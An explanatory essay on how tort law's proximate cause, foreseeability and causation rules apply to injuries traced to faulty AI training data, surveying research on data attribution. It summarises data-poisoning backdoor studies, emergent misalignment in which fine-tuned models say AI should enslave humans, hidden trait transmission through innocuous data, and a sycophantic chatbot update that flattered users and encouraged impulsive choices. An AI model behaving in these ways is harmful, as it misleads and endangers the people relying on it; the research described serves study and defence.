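# Proximate cause and foreseeability for harms traced to training data

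## From a faulty dataset to a tort claim

Tort law decides when an injured person can make someone else pay for the injury. A careless act can have endless consequences, but courts make the wrongdoer pay for only some of them. This limit is called proximate cause, or scope of liability. It depends largely on foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the wrongdoer's position would have anticipated this kind of harm.

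Judges developed the concepts of proximate cause and foreseeability long before anyone trained a neural network, and AI systems are hard to fit within them. Engineers don't write most of an AI system's behavior directly. The system learns it from training data, which includes pretraining text, labeled examples, human ratings and fine-tuning sets. If that data contains an error and someone is hurt, the firms that handled the data may never have dealt with the victim, and some may never have heard of one another.

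Most of the relevant law is American, and American tort law is mainly state common law, which judges make case by case and differs somewhat from state to state. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) notes that only in the last few years have courts begun to hear the first large batch of suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents. Much of the analysis therefore starts from older cases about other goods. It matters throughout whether a court has decided a point, has only let a claim proceed, or has not yet heard an argument that so far only scholars make.

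### The production chain

Early machine-learning systems usually had one maker, often a single researcher, who did everything from gathering data to testing the result. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe how that work has since split among many firms. Their example is an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One organization trains a large language model, and a second adapts it for health care using records from two unrelated hospitals.

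The chain starts with collection. A data vendor collects, licenses or sells data, and a model developer may also gather its own text from the web or generate synthetic data with an existing model. The vendor controls what goes into its dataset and is best placed to know where the data came from, but it often does not know what the buyer will build. Nobody has read more than a small fraction of a web-scale collection.

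Labelers come next. They are the people or firms that tag, rank or write examples from which a model learns, for instance by marking that a scan shows a fracture or that one answer is better than another. They see individual records more closely than anyone later in the process, but they work from instructions somebody else wrote and rarely see the finished product.

The base-model developer pretrains the general-purpose model that others build on. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds in a piece of text, compares the model's prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After a vast number of rounds, the model predicts text well but can do nothing else. The developer chooses and filters the data, so it has more control than any other party over what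 the model learns. However, the weights contain no entry that an engineer could match to a single record.

Human feedback then turns a text predictor into an assistant. People judge the model's answers, and the developer uses their judgments to train a separate reward model. The reward model scores further answers in bulk, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. A mistake in the human judgments passes through two rounds of training before it reaches a user. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers now also reward correct results directly.

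A fine-tuner trains an existing model further for a narrower use. It knows that use and its own data, but usually knows little about the base model's training data. Its control over the model depends on how the base-model developer released it. Ramakrishnan explains that with a closed model, the fine-tuner works through the developer's interface without direct access to the weights, and the developer can restrict or withdraw access at any time. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that ability.

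The last party is the deployer, which puts the finished system to use with customers, patients, employees or the public. It chooses the users, standing instructions, safeguards and amount of human checking. It is also the first to see how the system affects real people, though it may know nothing about the training data.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes to assign responsibility by going through this pipeline and grading each party's deliberate choices by how specific they were and how foreseeable their results were. But the proposal assigns data selection to "the AI developer". If a vendor sold the data and a contractor labeled them, several parties are involved in that layer, and the hard question is how to divide responsibility among them.

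Limited knowledge makes the division harder. Hopkins and colleagues represent the supply chain as a directed graph, with an arrow from each dataset or model to whatever is built from it. A party typically knows its immediate suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but seldom the whole graph. A fine-tuner might buy a dataset without knowing that it overlaps with the base model's training data, and end up with a model that is overconfident on the shared records. In the same work, explanations of a model's predictions became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider, because each firm had to base its explanation on those it received from upstream.

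Hopkins and colleagues also use their graph to make precise the complaint that AI components blend. Each component is produced by an operation on its inputs. A chain is non-modular when two different sets of operations, with one operation for each component, would yield a final model with the same behavior, so that no one could tell from the final model alone which set produced it. They compare the result to a blended soup, in contrast to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and color when taken apart and would make it easy to trace a failure to its maker. How far experiments can recover the original components from the final model is a separate technical question, and much of the law of causation depends on the answer.

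### How data can be at fault

Data can go wrong in at least six ways. Apart from the health-care algorithm, the instances here are plausible ones and not documented cases.

- Wrong facts: a web page repeats an outdated maximum dose for a painkiller, and a model that learned from the page passes it on.
- Wrong labels: a tired reader tags scans with small tumors as clear. A label can also be accurate and stand for the wrong thing. Hilbert recounts how the designers of an algorithm for allocating extra care used patients' past costs as a proxy for their medical need, which biased access to care against Black patients. Tools of that type affect roughly 200 million people a year in the United States.
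- Unrepresentative samples: a collection of skin photographs comes almost entirely from pale-skinned patients. Every diagnosis in it is right, and the resulting tool still misses melanomas on dark skin.
- Planted data: an attacker fills public forums with praise for a software package that contains malicious code, hoping that a coding assistant will learn to recommend it.
- Hazardous or abusive content: a scraped collection includes working instructions for a nerve agent, or sexual images of children. With the instructions, their accuracy is what makes them dangerous.
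- Ratings that reward bad behavior: raters give high marks to answers that agree with them, and the model learns to agree with a user who has decided to stop taking his medication.

These faults differ in who could have caught them, which will matter whenever a developer tries to blame its supplier. A clerk with a reference book can spot a wrong dose in a single record. Judging whether a sample is representative requires knowing whom the tool will serve, and the vendor may not know that. In the health-care example, the cost records could have been flawless, because the fault lay in the choice to train on them.

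Plaintiffs have so far mostly sued over the finished system. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the twelve cases include allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Coordination is procedural and does not decide fault. Ratings that favored agreeable answers could cause such behavior, but so could other design choices, and a plaintiff who blamed the ratings would need evidence that they caused it.

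### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan calls it the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. A plaintiff must prove each element on a balance of probabilities, meaning it is more than 50 percent likely.

The first element is duty, meaning that the defendant must have owed the victim an obligation to take care. Modern American courts define this obligation broadly, and people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe it. Duty is seldom an obstacle in bodily injury cases, though a court can still rule out a whole category of claims by finding no duty.

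Breach means that the defendant fell short of what a reasonable person would have done. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, considers how this might apply to people who build AI. Developers would not be excused for being ignorant of a commonly used technique or for following a careless industry custom, but they would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet taken up. The standard also depends on the job. A court might expect a modeler to have the knowledge of someone with a doctorate in machine learning, but compare an analyst who cleans training data only with a high school or college graduate. The people closest to a data error may therefore face the lowest standard. Their employer generally shares liability for careless acts they commit on the job, but Choi points out that AI companies might try to avoid this by using independent contractors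 for data work.

Proving breach can be expensive because the defendant holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a plaintiff reach the jury based on the model's behavior alone when that behavior was plainly a malfunction. Courts already allow a similar inference in some ordinary accident cases, but its extension to AI models is not yet law.

The plaintiff must next show cause in fact, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful act or that the act was a substantial factor in it. Showing that the AI system was involved is often easy. If a fully autonomous car drives into a barrier, nobody doubts that its driving caused the crash. Cause in fact is much harder to show when the wrongful act is including a set of bad records among billions of good ones.

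Proximate cause then excludes harms that are too remote or too unlike what anyone would have expected. An intervening act is conduct by someone else, after the defendant's act, that helps cause the harm. If it breaks the connection between the defendant's act and the harm, lawyers call it a superseding cause. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument for a superseding cause if a third party has retrained the developer's model and the new version behaves quite differently. He gives little weight to the argument that the model itself was the intervening actor, since the developer released it without proper controls.

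Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered an injury that negligence law recognizes. Bodily harm and property damage qualify, but purely financial loss usually does not, and emotional harm alone often does not. These limits would keep many harms from bad data out of court.

### Product liability, and whether software is a product

A second route is product liability, which holds makers and sellers of a defective product liable for the harm it does, in some cases without proof of carelessness. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* (2026) traces the doctrine to mass production, which put so many intermediaries between maker and buyer that contract claims failed and carelessness inside a factory became very hard to prove. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers could best guard against the hazards of defective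 products and insure against the cost. His court later adopted the idea.

The plaintiff must still prove one of three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's specifications, and a warning defect if its maker fails to tell users about a danger. For a design defect, California courts use two tests: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of the design outweigh its benefits, given the safer alternatives available.

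Data faults don't fit neatly into the distinction between manufacturing and design defects. A mislabeled record resembles an error on the production line, but it affects every copy of the model, as a design flaw does. Ramakrishnan doubts that serious flaws in a foundation model count as manufacturing defects. If they do not, the plaintiff has to argue that there was a reasonable alternative design, which makes the claim close to one for negligence.

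The choice of route still affects who pays. Product liability can reach every commercial seller in the chain of distribution, even one that was not careless. It does not reach parties that sold or distributed nothing, such as a company that uses its own model internally. It almost certainly does not reach a developer that gives a model away with no commercial motive. A labeling firm that sells hours of work could fairly argue that it provides a service rather than a product.

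All this assumes that software is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also includes other items that are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* (Lubin, 2025) surveyed all fifty states and found no consistent answer for software. Some states require a product to be tangible, others define the term more broadly, and others don't define it.

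California judges have disagreed about whether product liability claims can proceed against social media platforms. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a suit over addictive social media features, the court threw out the product claims because platforms are intangible and people use them differently. It compared applying the doctrine to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". The negligence claims survived, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. In *Neville v. Snap*, a suit over fentanyl sold to minors through Snapchat, another California court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed. A federal court in the parallel national litigation looked at individual features and declined to classify platforms as a whole.

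The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed a teenager's suicide. A federal trial judge in Florida treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not about the ideas or expressions within it. She ruled on a motion to dismiss, before the parties had presented evidence, and they agreed to settle in January 2026. Her distinction could hurt plaintiffs whose claims rest on faulty training data. If a chatbot displays a wrong dose, the defendant will argue that the injury came from the information the chatbot gave, not from a defect in the app. The plaintiff will answer that training on unchecked records is a design choice like any other.

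Scholars disagree about whether the law should treat software and AI models as products. SCOCAblog argues that an app is made and sold like any other product, no different from a hammer. Ramakrishnan finds the case for treating AI models as products weaker than many of his colleagues suppose, and thinks product liability could at most supplement negligence. Choi adds that, in practice, supplying an AI system looks less like selling a hammer because teams of people keep managing and servicing the system after its release.

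### The dosing example

An invented case can test the rules. A data vendor hires a labeling firm to mark the unit of each dose in a large set of medical dosing records. For some of the children's records, the firm marks milliliters where the hospital meant milligrams. The drug is a syrup with 10 milligrams in each milliliter, so a child who should get 5 milligrams would get 50 under the faulty record. The vendor sells the set to a base-model developer, which trains on it together with a great deal of other text. A fine-tuner adapts the model for clinics. A clinic deploys it, and a nurse asks it for a child's dose. The answer is ten times too high. The nurse follows it, and the child suffers a lasting injury with damages of $3 million.

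Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a similar pending suit, which alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led a man to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. The claim concerns the system's answers, and it would extend to a dataset only if someone could show that the answers came from it.

In the invented case, everyone except the child can be blamed for something, and each can blame someone else. The labeling firm made the original mistake but never sold anything to a clinic. The vendor sold the records without catching the mistake, and may argue that it supplied raw material to an expert buyer; special rules apply to sellers of parts and raw materials. The base-model developer trained on records it could have sampled and checked, though it built a general-purpose model and not a dosing tool. The fine-tuner knew that clinics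 would rely on the answers and could have tested them against a standard reference. The clinic gave its staff the tool, and as an employer it may also be liable for the nurse, who could have noticed that the dose was far too large for a child.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article that starts from the law on component suppliers, proposes that courts weigh five factors: the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which a precaution would have been most efficient, the setting in which the system ran, whether a supplier should have foreseen the specific use, and how much each party contributed to the harm. Here those factors point to different parties. The labeling firm could have fixed the error most cheaply, the fine-tuner had the best reason to look for it, and the nurse had the last chance to stop it. A court would still have to decide which of them owes the family the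 $3 million, and in what shares.

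## What can be shown about how training data shapes a model's behavior

Before a court divides the damages in the dosing example, the family has to show that the mislabeled records caused the clinic's wrong answer. In toxic chemical cases, courts split this kind of proof into general causation, which is whether a substance can cause a disease at all, and specific causation, which is whether it caused the plaintiff's disease. A worker with leukemia might use large health studies to prove that benzene can cause the disease and still fail to prove that it caused their own case, because people who never handled benzene get leukemia too.

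Training data raises two questions about causation. One is whether mislabeled dosing records can make a model give wrong doses. The other is whether those records produced the particular answer that a nurse read. Researchers know much more about the first question, because they can train two models that differ only in their data and compare the results. Toxicologists can't run the equivalent experiment, since it would mean giving people a suspected poison.

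### How little data it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of an argument a defendant would naturally make, that a few hundred bad records could not matter among so many good ones. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The intended behavior was to produce gibberish.

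Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the attack worked about as well after they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

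This badly weakens the argument from percentages, but the result doesn't transfer directly to the dosing records. A trigger phrase is rare by design, so nothing in the clean text contradicts what the model learns from the planted documents, whereas a wrong children's dose competes with every correct mention of the drug. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

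### Narrow data with broad effects

Bad data can also change behavior unrelated to the data's subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole. On a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or malicious, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The team named this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

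The control experiments matter most for causation. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The harm therefore came from the combination of the code and its context, so a vendor could sell records that are harmless in one training set and damaging in another.

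Other researchers have produced the effect with data closer to the dosing example. Betley and colleagues report that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, among other narrow datasets, led to misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. But most of these datasets were at least partly synthetic, and many consisted entirely of bad examples, whereas real collections contain mostly good records with some errors. In one follow-up that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the examples were insecure code.

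That threshold may be falsely reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model was trained on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal dishes without fish. It looked fine on the standard questions but misbehaved when a question involved fish or the sea. A developer or an expert witness could run the standard tests, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the model was fine.

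The effect of training data also depends on the model that receives it, much as a toxin's effect depends on the patient's susceptibility. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models before any harmful fine-tuning and found that it helped predict how misaligned their answers to particular questions would later be. In a lawsuit, a data vendor could use this finding to blame the base-model developer.

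### Data that looks harmless

Anyone who knew what to look for could have spotted the bad records described so far. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that data need not be visibly bad to change a model's behavior. They instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The rate at which the student named the owl as its favorite animal rose from 12 percent to more than 60 percent. Students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers showed no such shift.

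The team calls this subliminal learning and found that it can also pass on dangerous traits. They had a teacher model with emergent misalignment write number sequences, then removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. About 10 percent of the resulting student's answers were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher instead wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the team discarded every solution that was wrong or showed signs of misalignment, about 8 percent of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers.

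The trait passed only between models that started from the same base model or a very closely matched one. Consistent with this, the team proved that if teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that imitates the teacher on any data will almost always move in a similar direction.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is much more fragile than it first appeared. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In models with public weights, they found that the effect was usually strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. In one setup, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its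 answers under the system prompt used in its training but in only 12.9 percent without it, not far above the unmodified model's 8.9 percent. The disagreement is hard to settle for OpenAI's models, which showed some of the clearest effects, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

The narrower reading is safer for a court, because nobody has shown that innocent-looking data routinely corrupts models. But a vendor that sells text generated by another model can't show that its dataset is safe just by having people read it.

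### User feedback and GPT-4o

Evidence about ratings from ordinary users comes mainly from a GPT-4o update, released by OpenAI on April 25, 2025, that accidentally made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

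According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

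OpenAI had the records, so its explanation carries weight, but it was a diagnosis, which the company called an "early assessment", rather than the result of an experiment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the feedback signal. It would also be hard to point to a faulty record, because each thumbs-up could have been an honest report of what a user liked. If there was a fault, it lay in how much weight OpenAI gave the ratings.

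### Retraining without the suspect data

General causation gets the family only halfway. To show that particular records caused a particular output, an expert would ideally train the model again without them and see what changes. Researchers write the trained weights as $\theta$ and the weights after training without the records $z$ as $\theta_{-z}$. If $f$ measures some behavior, such as the probability that the model recommends 50 milligrams, then removing the records changes that behavior by

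$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta).$$

Retraining a model once without the disputed data is not enough to show how that data affected its behavior. Training starts from partly random weights and usually shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) therefore used 12 runs for each comparison in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. That is affordable for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but for a large base model it would mean repeating a very expensive training run several times.

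Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45 percent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth that an attribution method ranked as most influential lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Some examples therefore mattered more than others, but hardly any were indispensable, because a random 5 percent of the data was enough to produce roughly the full effect. Someone who supplied a fifth of the bad advice could truthfully say that the model would have turned out much the same without it.

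The measured effect of bad records can also depend on whether the comparison deletes them or corrects them. The labeling firm wrote the wrong unit, so if it had done its job, the records would still have been in the training set, with the right unit. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless conversations. Deleting a selected quarter of the bad examples had little measurable effect, but replacing them with correct answers to the same questions cut the rate of misalignment by about a third. Two experts could therefore give a jury opposite answers about whether the records mattered, depending on whether they deleted or corrected them.

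The firm could object that relying on the second experiment would hold it responsible for the benefit of good data as well as the harm of bad data. This objection has some merit, because in the same work, training an already damaged model on correct answers to other medical questions helped about as much as correcting the original answers. Still, if the firm had promised accurate labels, the family should be able to compare the actual model with one trained on accurate labels. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing data, changing its weight and replacing it are different interventions, and that an estimate of the effect of one does not support a conclusion about another.

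### Influence functions

Because retraining is so expensive, researchers have developed methods that estimate its result. These methods are called data attribution. The best known are influence functions, which start from the finished model and calculate how it would shift if one training example counted slightly less. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

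$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z).$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is the output under investigation, and $\theta^*$ is the trained model's weights. $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to a piece of text. $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. $H$, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over all the training data curves around the current weights. Where it curves sharply, even a small change in the weights would noticeably raise the loss on the rest of the data, so one example can't move them far.

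The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient for $z$ gives the direction in which that example pulled the weights, $H^{-1}$ converts the pull into an actual change in the weights, and multiplying that change by the gradient for $z'$ gives its effect on the output. A positive score means the example made the output more likely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates how much higher the output's loss would have been without the example.

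Suppose, as a toy example, that a model has one weight, the average of ten recorded doses. Nine records list 5 milligrams and a faulty one lists 50, so the average is 9.5. With the usual squared-error loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$ for a record $y$, the faulty record's gradient is 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 and the curvature is 1. The method divides the gradient by the curvature and by the number of records, and so predicts that removing the faulty record would lower the average by 4.05, to 5.45. Actually removing it gives 5. The estimate is good but not exact, even though this is about the easiest case for the method.

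The formula fits neural networks much less well. It assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, but a network's loss has a far more complicated shape, and developers usually stop training before reaching any bottom. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that the score for a neural network shows how the trained model would respond if an example counted for more, and does not directly predict the result of retraining without it. The Hessian is also too large to use directly, because it has a row and a column for every weight, or a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. Practical methods such as EK-FAC and TrackStar replace it with something smaller, which adds further error.

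### How well the estimates match retraining

The method in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backward through every step of the training run to calculate how each example affected the final output. It can then predict the effect of removing any group of examples by adding up their individual effects, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared this method with alternatives that need less computation. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and retrained it 400 times with parts of the data missing. For each of 50 outputs, they checked how well each method ranked the retrained models by how much that output would change. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no better than chance.

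| Method | What it needs from the training run | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A replay of every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved copies of the model | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC scored far better than TrackStar and EK-FAC. An expert who used TrackStar or EK-FAC would have something better than a guess, but a cross-examiner could effectively challenge those numbers. MAGIC's score looks strong enough to use as evidence in court, at least for fine-tuning a small model. Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights that they had fine-tuned on biosecurity text. Removing the 10 percent of words and word fragments that MAGIC ranked highest hurt the model's performance about 21 times as much as removing a random 10 percent.

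MAGIC worked poorly when Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied it to the entire pretraining of a model with only 86 million weights. The calculation runs backward through tens of thousands of steps, and its numbers grew a little at each one, until 44.7 percent of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth made every score finite, but agreement with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. The method did work over stretches of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, where agreement was between 0.86 and 0.99.

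Lee and colleagues also found that the patterns for whole categories of data carried over to another run with a different random seed or different settings, but their rankings of individual blocks of text did not. When they resumed training from a saved copy of the model and left out all the worked arithmetic examples, the model solved none of its 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they left out the same amount of data at random. This makes testimony about a vendor's whole dataset much easier to defend than testimony about a single record.

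Facts are especially hard to trace to training data, which makes a case about a wrong dose harder to prove. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, so they knew which sentences a good tracing method should find. Even with the best method, at most 35 percent of the ten sentences ranked highest for a fact mentioned both halves of it, such as Paris and France. In one test on Wikipedia, 66 percent mentioned only one half. They also cite earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which a document supporting the fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked documents only 30 to 55 percent of the time.

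Tracing an error to particular training data may be hard partly because a model's grasp of a fact doesn't depend only on the sentences that state it. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences from Wikipedia and trained again, accuracy on the affected facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 percent. A model can sometimes reach the right answer from other clues, and presumably a wrong one too, so the clinic's model might have output 50 milligrams even without the faulty records. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that attribution gets worse when several training documents carry the same information or when distracting documents surround the relevant one.

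Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame". In an example described by Matlin and colleagues, other researchers tried to make a small model less toxic by removing the documents with the highest influence scores. Removing the top 10 percent reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common words or from odd words in harmless documents. A later version of the method, which analyzed individual words and their immediate neighbors, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

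### Text matching

A method that needs less computation is to search the training data for the model's own words. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training text of the institute's open models for passages that match part of an answer word for word. Once someone has built the index, a search takes seconds and requires no retraining or gradients.

A match proves that the developer had the text in its training data, which could be very useful if the developer denies it. It doesn't prove that the model gave the answer because of that text. Matlin and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which identifies what shaped the model. Text matching is corroborative. A short phrase such as "give 50 mg" might appear in thousands of documents about other drugs, and a model can repeat a false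 claim in words that appear in none of its training documents. A word-for-word search would also have failed in the owl example. The expert can only run such a search with access to the training text.

### What an expert witness could say today

In the dosing case, an expert could say with some confidence that a small number of bad records can change a model's behavior and that training on bad medical advice can make its answers harmful. None of these experiments used dosing records with the wrong unit, so the expert should also run one that does.

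Proof of specific causation depends heavily on when the records entered the model. If the fine-tuner had used them, an expert could fine-tune the same base model a dozen times on the faulty records and a dozen times on corrected ones, ask each version the nurse's question many times, and report how often it gave the tenfold dose. If that answer was common in the first group and nearly absent in the second, that would be strong evidence. Because models usually generate words partly at random, the expert could report how often the error occurs but not that the records produced this one answer, and whether that is enough is a legal question.

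In the example, though, the base-model developer trained on the records during pretraining. The next best option would be to restart training from a copy of the model saved before the records went in. Souly and colleagues ran some of their experiments this way, using a model family whose makers had published the training code, saved copies of the model and the internal state of the training process. If there is no such copy, the expert could train smaller models from scratch, but would then have to persuade the court that the large model behaves like the small ones.

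An expert should not claim to have found the single record that caused an answer, at least for a model of commercial size. No one should use influence scores to divide responsibility by percentage, either. Matlin and colleagues note that the scores of individual documents do not add up to the effect of the group, so a vendor whose records have 30 percent of the total score did not necessarily cause 30 percent of the problem.

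Better testimony would need records that many companies may not keep:

- The exact data used in training, after the developer's own filtering, with the source of each part. If another model generated the data, the expert needs to know which one.
- Saved copies of the model from different points in training, along with the code, settings, random seeds and order of the examples.
- The data and reward signals from all later training, including how much weight each signal had. Without these, nobody could test OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy episode.
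- Logs of the conversation that led to the injury, showing the model version, the system prompt, and any documents or stored memories that the system added. The wrong dose might have come from one of those documents and not from training at all.

The family would start with none of this. The clinic might have the logs, and the developer would have most of the rest. Hilbert describes the difficulty as one of evidence, since the harm may be plainly foreseeable while the company holds the information needed to prove its cause. Publishing a model's weights only partly solves this. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders can get the final version of models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, but not the copies from earlier in training. An expert can fine-tune such a model as often as the budget allows, but can't replay its pretraining.

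## Proving cause in fact when tracing is incomplete

The family in the dosing case has to persuade a jury that someone's carelessness probably caused the injury, but it doesn't have to trace the wrong dose to a particular record. Juries always infer causation. Abraham (2013) points out in *Self-Proving Causation* that nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on what would have happened if the defendant had behaved differently. Even when a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the evidence of cause is circumstantial, though very strong.

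### But-for cause and substantial factors

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which a defendant's carelessness caused the harm only if reasonable care would have prevented it.

The but-for test works poorly when bad training data is redundant. In the career-advice experiments, a vendor that supplied a fifth of the bad examples could argue that its share made no difference, and if every vendor could argue this, nobody would be liable. But Abraham notes that courts set the test aside when each of several causes would have been enough alone. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Since a random 5 percent of the bad advice had roughly the full effect, a fifth was probably enough by itself, and the vendor's defense would probably fail.

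Smaller contributions are harder to classify. In the backdoor experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. If five careless vendors each supplied 100, no vendor's documents would have been enough alone, and the other four vendors' 400 would have caused the harm anyway. A court that followed the current Restatement could still count each vendor's documents as a cause, because they could complete a group large enough to cause the harm.

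Some states ask instead whether the carelessness was a substantial factor in the injury. This test may be no easier to meet. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeal decided under Connecticut law, Judge Guido Calabresi (1998) explained that a plaintiff in Connecticut must generally meet it by showing that the carelessness was a but-for cause of the injury, that it was of a kind that makes such an injury more likely, and that it was a proximate cause.

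### Turning error rates into a probability

Suppose an expert trains some models with the faulty dosing records and others without them. With the records, 5 in every 1,000 answers give the tenfold dose. Without them, 2 in 1,000 do. Of every five wrong answers, then, two would have occurred anyway and the records account for the other three. If $p_1$ is the error rate with the records and $p_0$ the rate without them, the share of errors attributable to the records is

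$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{5 - 2}{5} = 60\%.$$

This 60 percent share is more than half, so the family has shown that the records probably caused the answer the nurse read, and it would recover its full $3 million. If the rate with the records were only 3 in 1,000, the share would be 33 percent and the family would recover nothing, even though the records raised the error rate by half. To meet the standard, the family must show that the records more than doubled the error rate, here to above 4 in 1,000. A federal appeals court applied this doubling requirement in 1995 to claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects, though not every court treats it as a fixed threshold.

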